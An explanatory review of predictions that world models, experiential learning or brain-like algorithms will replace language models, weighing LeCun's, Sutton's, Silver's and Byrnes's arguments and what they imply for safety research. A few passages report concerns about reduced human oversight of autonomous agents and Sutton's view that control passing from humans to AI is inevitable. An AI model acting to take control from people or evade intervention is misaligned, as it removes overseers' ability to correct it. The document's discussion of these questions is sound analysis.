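# Predictions that world models, experiential learning or brain-like AI will replace language models, and what they imply for safety research

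## Language models and the three systems expected to replace them

Large language models are the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products. They write prose and software, solve mathematical problems and, given tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Much of the research on making advanced AI safe now concerns them. But several prominent researchers expect AI that matches people across intellectual work to come from something else. Yann LeCun, who headed fundamental AI research at Meta before founding AMI Labs, expects it from systems that learn a model of the physical world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, expect it from agents that learn from their own experience. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, expects it from an algorithm like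 the brain's. If any of them is right, some of today's safety research may concern the wrong kind of AI.

### How language models learn

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its training begins with pretraining. For each position in an enormous body of text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is an average of negative log-probabilities:

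L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the network gave to token xₜ based on all the tokens before it. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. People wrote most of the text, so pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour.

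A pretrained network continues documents, so developers use post-training to make it answer questions. They fine-tune the network on examples of good answers, again by next-token prediction. Then they apply reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that human raters prefer and, more recently, answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from an online course on post-training, uses LeCun's 2016 cake metaphor to describe the proportions, with prediction as the bulk of the cake, fine-tuning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Reinforcement learning's share has since grown. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, repeats a guess that it takes 20 per cent of training compute, and allows that the true figure could exceed half.

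The term "language model" usually covers more than the bare text predictor. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, includes versions that handle images, the effects of post-training, and the tools and software that turn a model into an agent. Under this definition, adding a camera or a search engine to a language model does not fulfil a prediction that language models will be replaced.

### Reinforcement learning

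In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step t the agent observes its situation, or state, sₜ; it takes an action aₜ; and it receives a number, the reward rₜ₊₁. The reward function is the rule that fixes this number. The agent's own rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means changing the policy so as to increase the discounted return:

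Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps after the next one counts for about 37 per cent as much.

Rewards are often rare, which makes it hard to tell which actions earned them. A value function helps. It estimates the return to expect from a given state under the current policy, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], and the agent can learn it from one step to the next by computing

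δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

A positive δ means things turned out better than the old estimate, so the algorithm raises that estimate and makes the last action more likely in future. Sutton used chess as an example in *Richard Sutton* (2025), his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Taking an opponent's piece earns no reward under the rules, but it raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could keep an agent learning through the ten years it takes to build a company.

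His full agent also has a perception component, which builds the state from raw observations, and a transition model, which predicts what will follow from each action. A transition model is a world model, and reinforcement learning that uses one to plan is called model-based.

Post-training fits language models into this scheme by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. *RL in Name Only?* criticizes this practice, arguing that a state made up only of the agent's own past actions is a degenerate case that hardly needs the scheme. The objection is weaker for coding agents, whose state also includes output from the programs they run.

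### Three proposed successors

LeCun objects to the data language models learn from. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, an explainer for the French data-protection authority, summarises the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out his alternative. He argues that animals and people acquire common sense about the physical world largely by watching it. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that cornering too fast causes a skid, which a person can foresee. LeCun therefore wants a world model that learns from video and other sensor data and predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, without unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves on a tree. The system would choose its actions by predicting their consequences, and AMI Labs promises planning "subject to safety guardrails". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025),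 LeCun also called for lasting memory and the ability to reason.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the best human data in mathematics, coding and science will soon run out, and that existing data doesn't contain the discoveries people have yet to make. They propose experiential learning, in which an agent gains its abilities mainly by interacting with an environment. The agent would learn for years from one continuous stream of observations and actions, and its rewards would come from measured consequences. For example, a health assistant's rewards would depend on the user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results. Human raters, by contrast, usually judge advice before anyone has tried it, so they cannot reward good ideas they fail to recognise.

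Byrnes thinks language models fall short because of their learning algorithm. He believes the human cortex runs a single, fairly uniform algorithm that is more powerful than anything in a language model. Nobody understands it yet, but he expects somebody to eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it, and he calls the result brain-like AGI. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) describes it as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that has not yet been invented, with an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates their value.

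All three proposals include a world model, so they differ less in design than in how much work their proponents think remains. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with the right choice of algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation, while Byrnes thinks the central insight is missing.

| Who | What language models lack | What would supply it | When | Safer or more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
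| LeCun | Understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, planning | World models learned from video and other sensor data | In 2022 he called world-model design the main obstacle to progress "over the coming decades" | Safer: "by design not by fine-tuning", in the talk on Language Log |
| Sutton and Silver | Goals in the world, learning during use, knowledge beyond the human record | Agents that learn from long streams of their own experience | In 2025 Silver and Sutton called the transition "imminent" | Some risks grow and some shrink; Sutton separately calls succession, the passing of control from humans to AI, inevitable |
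| Byrnes | The general learning algorithm of the cortex | Brain-like AGI | "Probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1* | Far more dangerous |

The dates refer to different events. Byrnes is predicting when a new kind of AI will arrive. Silver and Sutton predict an imminent change in the main source of training data, which they think may already have begun inside language models. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

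Needing a new idea also doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that expects a situation to last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, the network design behind language models. Under this rule, the chance of waiting more than x further years for an advance of that size is 9/(9 + x), so the chance of one within three years is one in four. The calculation is crude and assumes that one such advance would be enough. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who concludes that AGI is far off because language models are not the way to reach it.

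LeCun and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions about safety from a shared premise. LeCun expects designers to build limits into the planner. Byrnes imagines developers who reach the "reward function" slot in their code and have no idea what to put there. Silver and Sutton take an intermediate position. They concede that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning unlike ours will be harder to interpret. But they also argue that users can correct the agents' rewards over time, and that the time physical experiments take may slow self-improvement.

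### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that matches people across intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. People in this debate use stricter or different standards. Byrnes asks whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He cares about whether a system can work things out, regardless of what it knows at the start. Few individual people would pass this test, and a language model could transform whole industries while failing it. Byrnes admits in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that he finds it tricky to turn the limitation he has in mind into concrete predictions about what future models will fail to do, which makes his forecast hard to refute before the outcome is known.

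LeCun rejects the term AGI because human intelligence is quite specialised. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence", the phrase behind his company's name, though he still speaks of "human-level AI". Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition a squirrel has most of what matters, and Sutton told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He is therefore less impressed by a language model that proves theorems than someone who judges intelligence by intellectual work would be.

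### Four predictions, and a separate claim about safety

People who call language models a dead end may be making any of four predictions. The first is that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI. Byrnes guesses that they will, though he conceded in December 2025 that "LLMs haven't plateaued yet". Every further gain counts against this prediction. LeCun's best-known statement is weaker. He says that "just scaling up" language models will not produce human-level AI, which doesn't rule out getting there by scaling them up and adding something else.

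Language models could also remain as one part of a larger system. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent might use a language model's computations to choose actions during planning or to simulate the results. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta have built a small example by joining V-JEPA 2, their video world model, to a language model so that it can answer questions about videos.

Outright replacement is a stronger prediction, and it does not depend on a plateau, because language models could keep improving and still lose to something cheaper or better. Patel pressed Sutton on why experiential learning could not start from a language model. Sutton granted that it could in principle, but argued from history that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and that methods that scale with computation alone then overtake them. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*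 raises a similar challenge, arguing that almost any new method can be combined with imitation, so developers would add an early, weak version of it to a language model to get quicker returns. If so, replacement would look gradual to people living through it, and they might disagree about whether it had happened.

Finally, language models might themselves discover what replaces them. This would require them to be good enough to do original research, which is hard to reconcile with an early plateau. Byrnes doubts it will happen and expects language models to help the way a good software library does. He adds that he is not sure he cares, because the dangers he studies begin after the discovery, whoever makes it.

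Replacing language models would not necessarily make safety work on them obsolete, since some of the same methods might work on their replacements. Older findings could also stop applying without any replacement, if heavier reinforcement learning changes language models enough. Byrnes acknowledges that people pessimistic about language models may fear that future versions will acquire the traits he attributes to their successors. He doubts that safety work on language models would carry over to brain-like AGI because the two would be trained differently. In *My AGI safety research*, he argues that aligning brain-like AGI has somewhat more in common with aligning the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with aligning language models.

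### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has built any of the three replacements, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it is theoretical and concerns what imitation can teach. The brain is a working example of general intelligence, but the many theories of the cortex contradict one another, and by Byrnes's account their simulations are toys. Experiments with world models and experiential agents test the ideas on a small scale. V-JEPA 2 can plan how a robot arm picks up and places objects, and AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go without learning from human games. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended real world. Other evidence comes from how language models have performed against earlier claims about their limits, from surveys of experts, and from the conduct of companies that have money at stake.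 Direct evidence would be a system of one of these three kinds that outperformed language models across open-ended intellectual work.

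## Theoretical arguments that imitating human text is not enough

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes each have a theoretical reason for thinking that training a system to continue human text is not enough. LeCun argues that the system's small mistakes accumulate, Sutton argues that it has no goal, and Byrnes argues that a fixed network cannot copy the way a person keeps learning. These arguments are mainly about pure imitation. Current language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so an argument that is right about imitation may not apply to them.

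### Compounding errors

LeCun's argument takes up one slide of a Harvard lecture. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, considers autoregressive models, the kind that produce text one token at a time. He pictures every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. In full, the argument runs:

1. Each new token has a probability e of taking the model outside the tree of correct answers.
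2. That probability is the same for every token and does not depend on what happened earlier.
3. A model that has left the tree never gets back in.
4. Therefore an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

The slide gives only the error rate, e, and the formula, which doesn't follow from it without the two intermediate premises. If e is 0.01, the formula gives a 100-token answer a 37 per cent chance of being right, and a 500-token answer, which is less than a page, a 0.7 per cent chance. LeCun concluded that these models are "doomed", that nobody can make them factual or controllable, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

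If the model corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, only one token in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer becomes 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The model still makes mistakes as often as before, but the assumption that it can never recover from them no longer holds.

Repairing a fixed share of mistakes as they occur only delays the decline, and the chance that the answer is correct is back down to 0.7 per cent by 50,000 tokens. The result changes if the model can go back and repair old mistakes. If it makes an error with probability e at each token and repairs an outstanding error with probability r at each later token, the chance that the answer is correct settles at r/(r + e), however long the answer gets. With e at 0.01 and r at 0.1, that is about 91 per cent.

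Language models do correct their own errors. In his interview with Sutton, Patel described a model that starts a mathematical problem one way, writes that the approach is wrong and begins again. The model cannot delete the tokens it has already produced, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this inability as the main structural weakness of language models. But someone who checks only the final answer will ignore the abandoned attempt, and as a remedy the paper proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to correct whole segments of their reasoning.

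Earlier mistakes can also raise the chance of later ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of this effect. If q is the failure rate at a step with no errors before it and c is the strength of the effect, the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q and c both at 0.01, the hundredth step fails 2.7 per cent of the time. The paper does not estimate c from data, so the equation shows a possible effect but not its actual size.

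An arithmetic experiment provides evidence for both sides. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately and confidently after correct digits than after wrong ones. The last digit doesn't depend on the others, so the wrong digits worsened a prediction they should not have affected. But the models must also have been able to tell a correct beginning from a wrong one, which a system needs to do before it can fix its errors.

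Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack a different assumption, that every token is equally risky. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and context largely settle:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If each of these key tokens carries a 1 per cent risk of error and the others carry none, a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens and a 64 per cent chance of being right. Arbuzov and colleagues then suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, perhaps up to some maximum, in which case reliability eventually stops falling with length. The 9 per cent figure does not support this step, because a constant share of key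 tokens would make their number grow in proportion to length. Reliability would still decay exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token carried the same risk. Arbuzov and colleagues call their account a synthesis and not a derivation, and they had not measured the number of key tokens together with the error rates for key and other tokens.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes LeCun's worry, but it assumes the disputed premise by defining error so that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. LeCun's formula is correct for a system that cannot recover from mistakes, but experiments are needed to determine how well a particular model recovers.

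### No goal and no right answer

Sutton's objection would apply even to a language model that never slipped. Reconstructed from the interview, it runs:

1. A system has knowledge only if something can show that knowledge to be right or wrong.
2. Reward does this for actions, and later events do it for predictions.
3. A text predictor learns what a person said in a given situation, and in use it receives neither reward nor correction.
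4. Therefore it has no goal and no real knowledge, and it gives later learning from experience nothing to build on.

Patel replied that a model will predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton answered that a real prediction leaves room for surprise, and that a system should change when what happens differs from what it predicted. He said a language model does not. Patel then suggested next-token prediction as the goal, but Sutton rejected that too because it doesn't change the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them ..."

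Sutton made a larger concession about mathematics. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. This means that "no goal" describes pretraining, not every language model. But he compared mathematics to planning, where a system works out the consequences of assumptions it already has, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn what its actions lead to.

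Sutton also denies that predicting what people say amounts to having a world model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds by comparing language models to the brain, which constantly predicts its own sensory input. The best way to predict what a tiger will look and sound like is to know things about tigers, such as that they often pounce, so learning to predict gives the brain a world model. Training on text similarly favours learning about the world, since knowing some chemistry makes the results section of a chemistry paper easier to predict. This only partly answers Sutton, because recorded text shows what followed other people's actions, and during pretraining the model never picks an action of its own to see what happens.

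In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitation is simply reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model earns a reward for guessing well. The comparison leaves out the effect of actions on what happens next, which is what Sutton cares about, because the next token in the training text is the same whatever the model guessed.

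Patel's better argument is that imitation makes learning from real outcomes possible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. If a network chose at random from 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷, so in practice it would never earn a reward. A model trained to imitate mathematicians succeeds often enough to improve. On this view, whether the imitative model counts as a "world model" matters much less than whether it helps the system learn from real outcomes.

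Patel adds that human data can be a good enough starting point even if it isn't the best one. AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better than AlphaGo, which had learned from them, but both were superhuman. He expects that methods without human data will eventually work better in general too, but he sees no reason why the first AGI must use one.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn much by imitation, and he cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, a skill with too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He said that infants move their eyes and wave their hands with no example to copy, and that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation. Even if he is right about infants, an artificial system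 might not have to acquire its abilities in the same order.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, finds it reasonable to think that a system that learns continually from the real world might be a better approach. But he calls Sutton's case against language models a form of essentialism, because it insists that the models can't do one thing since they lack another, even after someone has shown them doing both. This criticism fits Sutton's claim about goals, but it is weaker against his point about surprise, because a deployed model's weights don't change in response to what happens to it.

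Patel grants this point and a related one about efficiency. Most of a language model's computation happens in deployment, when it learns nothing. In training, marking an answer right or wrong gives the model at most one bit of information, though it may have written tens of thousands of tokens to produce that answer. Animals learn far more from each experience. Patel suggests giving a model a tool for fine-tuning itself and using reinforcement learning to train it to use the tool well, but he says he doesn't know how well this would work.

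### Copying a learner

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that language models would not gain the missing ability to keep learning by imitating people. He was rejecting the idea that, because people learn throughout their lives, a good enough imitator of them might also keep learning.

By continual learning he means something large, such as what AlphaZero goes through in a million games against itself or a person in twenty years of a career. The learner acquires new ways of thinking, builds further ones on top of them, and needs nobody to demonstrate the result. He complains that discussion of language models treats the problem as one of losing track of information, which longer inputs or better notes might solve. His argument runs:

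1. After imitation learning ends, the network's weights are fixed, and anything new has to live in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input.
2. A continual learner changes its own weights over millions of steps, and later changes depend on earlier ones.
3. To imitate that learner over a long period, the fixed network would have to simulate the learner's weights and the rule that updates them.
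4. No practical network can do this at scale.
5. Therefore imitation can copy what a learner knows at a given time, but not its further learning.

His example uses the deep Q network, a reinforcement learning system from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. The network plays *Breakout* from a random start and improves over a million iterations, while a transformer trains to predict its every move. Researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes argues that the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of playing far better than anything in its training data.

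Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable program, would be able to imitate a deep Q learning algorithm as it learns, because it would eventually find the algorithm itself and run it. Training a transformer to imitate the algorithm can only produce the transformer that best matches its behaviour, and that transformer would have to contain a different network and carry out millions of updates to it. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, with code that changes real weights. He thinks the same is true of people. A language model might imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning in between.

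Byrnes accepts research showing that networks with fixed weights can use their input to imitate a small number of weight updates, so his argument depends on how much learning the task requires. Some researchers have tried to go further with algorithm distillation, which trains transformers on the complete learning histories of other agents. Byrnes suspects that these transformers merely repeat strategies they saw in training. He suggests testing this by ending the training data well before the original agent reaches its best play, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond the play in that data. He found no such result in the three papers he had read.

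### Notes, memory and self-distillation

A language model can also write notes to itself. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that after each task a model should write short memories, which stay in its input from then on, and longer documentation, which it can look up. In the essay's example, the model has room for a million tokens of input and a typical task takes up half, leaving 500,000 tokens for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of memories per task, that space lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which is given the notes and compresses them.

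Developers could train this skill directly. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and other copies would use those notes on later tasks. The reward would depend on all the copies' results, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated, so the model also learns when to ignore its notes. According to the essay, this is an untested sketch, and real gains in intelligence would come only with the next model.

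Byrnes thinks notes fail where new concepts are involved. He imagines giving a linear algebra textbook as input to a language model whose training data contained none of the subject. Each sentence in the book connects one unfamiliar idea to another. The model processes the text through a fixed number of layers, and it can't understand eigenvectors in the upper layers unless the lower ones have already made sense of matrices. Over weeks of study, a human student's brain would change until the sentences made sense, but the model has to interpret the book and its own notes from scratch for every token it writes. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though nobody has run the experiment.

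One commenter replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing down what its upper layers work out, so that its lower layers can read it. Reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations and that the notes are only more text. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because the field's ideas are already well developed. If so, notes might be enough for a great deal of important work even if Byrnes is right about the thought experiment.

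Changing the weights after all is the more direct reply. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question x together with an expert's worked example c, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training then moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's by reducing

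L(θ) = D_KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) ).

Here π gives the probabilities of possible answers, θ is the student's weights, and D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student trains on its own answers, so it learns to handle the situations its mistakes lead to. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to copy the expert's text and tends to damage skills it already had.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested new knowledge using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in training.

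| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article supplied as input, no new training | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. In another experiment, one model learned three skills in turn (science questions, tool use and medicine) and kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost them. The method's advantage on science questions grew from four percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter model to seven with a 14-billion-parameter one. The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it still caused some forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the original method pulls the student all the way to the teacher's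 answer, which is the setting that most favours new learning.

These results show that a language model can learn new material after its main training without losing most of what it had learned before. They don't settle the dispute with Byrnes, because the teacher is the same model with an example added to its input, and it can teach only what it can understand from that input. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak at this and did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. For facts about disasters, giving the model the right article worked slightly better than changing its weights. Teaching linear algebra to a model that had not been trained on it would be much harder.

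Byrnes also argues, more basically, that the continual learning in such a system comes from the outer training loop, the code that gathers data and updates the weights, and not from anything the model learned by imitating people. He accepts that this loop is a genuine continual learning algorithm and calls its effectiveness a separate question. Even if a simple training loop around a language model were enough, his claim that imitation does not teach continual learning would still hold, but language models would not need replacing.

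A commenter asked whether the essay also covered post-trained models. Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several beliefs. He had not argued in the essay that language models get most of their ability from imitation, and he is not very confident in that view. But he said his reasoning supports the broader claim that a frozen network cannot reproduce long-term learning, even if its training included reinforcement learning. He also warned readers not to infer that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

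### Models that also learn by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning weakens the case against language models most on tasks whose results can be checked. Rewarding correct final answers also rewards the habits of checking and repair that lead to them, and the task provides the goal that Sutton says language models lack. During this training, the model's weights change in response to its own attempts, which is the kind of process Byrnes says is needed.

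Theoretical arguments don't establish how much such training can add to what a model learned by imitation. Some researchers suspect that it mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. One test is to sample k answers to each question and count a success if any of them is right. If training has only made good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up as k grows. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation kept its lead up to k = 128. But their method learns from expert examples, so the result is little evidence of what training on reward alone could achieve.

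Byrnes believes that a closed system of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. A commenter pointed to a recent system that seemed to make mathematical progress in roughly this way. Byrnes declined to argue the general question ("Time will tell!"), but noted that the system depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. His doubt, like Sutton's, is most convincing for tasks where nobody can write a program to check the answers, and for models after release, when their weights no longer change.

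## The human brain as evidence for a different learning algorithm

Byrnes looks to the human brain for an alternative to imitation, because the limits he sees in imitation don't show what to build instead. The brain is the one system everybody accepts as generally intelligent, and he infers that it runs a learning algorithm nobody has yet written down. He then estimates how much hardware, work and time it would take to get from discovering that algorithm to superintelligence. The brain is good evidence that the algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence for his estimates.

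### A cortex that starts out useless

The Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back. Together they make up about 90 per cent of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

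In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that the whole learning subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. A neural network with random weights starts the same way, as does a memory with nothing stored in it. In his account, genes still fix the rules for changing connections, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the brain is not a blank slate.

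His belief that the cortex runs one fairly uniform algorithm is a separate claim, since a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms could still learn from scratch. As evidence, he points out that the cortex varies smoothly between regions with three layers of cells and regions with six, whereas two unrelated computer programs, such as a list sorter and a logic puzzle solver, have no working versions in between. If one algorithm handles vision, speech and planning, the differences between those areas must come largely from what each has learned, much as transformers can learn to produce text, images or commands for a robot.

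Newborns offer a test, because any useful behaviour they haven't learned should come from outside the cortex. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex doesn't control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. Evidence from infants is hard to interpret, though. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has also been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn.

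Byrnes's most specific evidence is about how neurons are wired. The cerebellum contains some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every one of their connections, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If these connections are random at a small scale, the cells that receive the output must learn what it means. This argument works best for the cerebellum and the parts of the cortex that have similar cells. Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has assumed learning from scratch for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain, a reason other people can't easily check.

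### Rewards from the hypothalamus and brainstem

The steering subsystem works from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. But Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem's main job is to supply the reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The learning subsystem tries out sounds, and the brainstem rewards the better ones until the bird sings well. The song is innate in the ordinary sense, even though the bird had to learn to sing it.

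*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* compares this arrangement to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, the critic is a value function, and both learn from the prediction error. The agent plans with its world model. For example, a hungry child who remembers a tin of biscuits can predict that going to the kitchen will lead to food. The critic rates this plan highly, so the child goes. Eating a biscuit brings a reward from the steering subsystem. If the tin is empty, the critic lowers its estimate of the plan. Byrnes thinks the brain's critic tracks several quantities instead of one.

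Byrnes extends this account to compassion and the desire for justice, which he says also come from the innate reward function, directly or indirectly. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives several reasons. If a programmer permanently set the reward to zero in MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting as well as aggression. Byrnes also accepts Hume's principle that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do, and concludes that a world model can't supply motives by itself. Only the rodent findings are direct evidence about brains, and applying them to people is an extrapolation. If he is right, anyone who builds an AI of this kind will have to write a reward function for it, which is the problem his safety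 research addresses.

### The existence proof

Byrnes concludes from the human brain that a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists and that an AI using it could do anything that people and societies have done. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which must specify the whole body as well as the brain, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design as our ancestors on the savannah invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which those ancestors didn't need.

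If a computer can reproduce what the brain does, the brain proves that such an algorithm is possible. It is less clear that the algorithm must be simple. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, which would take up about a tenth of a megabyte as text. The genome therefore has room for a design thousands of times longer than that guide, even though much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Byrnes also relies on the intuition that an elaborate collection of special-purpose parts could never have invented quantum mechanics, while a learner built on general principles such as "things are often composed of other things" could.

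Another commenter objected to the farming example, because hunter-gatherers already burned land and encouraged food plants to grow. The objection does not apply to rockets or quantum mechanics, but people invented those partly by building on knowledge that their societies had accumulated. Byrnes answers that societies are made of brains, and that billions of today's language models left alone for thousands of years would not build a civilisation.

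Byrnes's best example is language. Children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created a new sign language, whereas a language model trained on data without language would never produce sentences. A commenter replied by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which artificial agents sharing a simulated world developed signals with interpretable meanings. Those agents learned by pursuing goals together, so the experiment is consistent with his view of imitation. It also suggests that ordinary neural networks trained this way can invent at least a simple code.

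### Does the cortex need a new algorithm?

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker believe that evolution gave the mind specialised modules. Others use the term "evolutionary pretraining" for the idea that the cortex starts life already able to do useful things. If either view is right, engineers who copied only the brain's learning rule would leave out something important. Byrnes agrees that people have many innate behaviours but attributes them to the hypothalamus and brainstem. He isn't sure whether most neuroscientists would agree with him, since few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. A veteran of the field whom he asked for an up-to-date reference suggested a book that was 25 years old.

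Biology may also contain more relevant detail than Byrnes allows. One commenter suspected that parts of the algorithm lie outside the genes, in cellular machinery that builds the brain as it grows. Byrnes generally answers claims about the brain's complexity by separating a learning algorithm from what it has learned. A trained image-recognition network, for example, is bewildering inside, but the procedure that trained it is comparatively simple. Researchers could copy some of the remaining detail from the neuroscience literature, including a 2016 map that divides the cortex into 180 areas. They could omit some of the rest, because people have lived independently and held down jobs without a cerebellum. His answer deals well with complexity that comes from learning, but it doesn't rule out complicated biochemistry in the learning rule itself.

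The most important objection for the future of language models is that transformers may already do what the cortex does. One commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum), thought that both build a giant predictive model of the world. If so, language models would be missing the steering subsystem and other regions below the cortex, and AGI might be a language model with extra parts attached. Another commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better. This suggests that the choice of network design isn't limiting progress, but it could equally mean that all these designs share a limitation.

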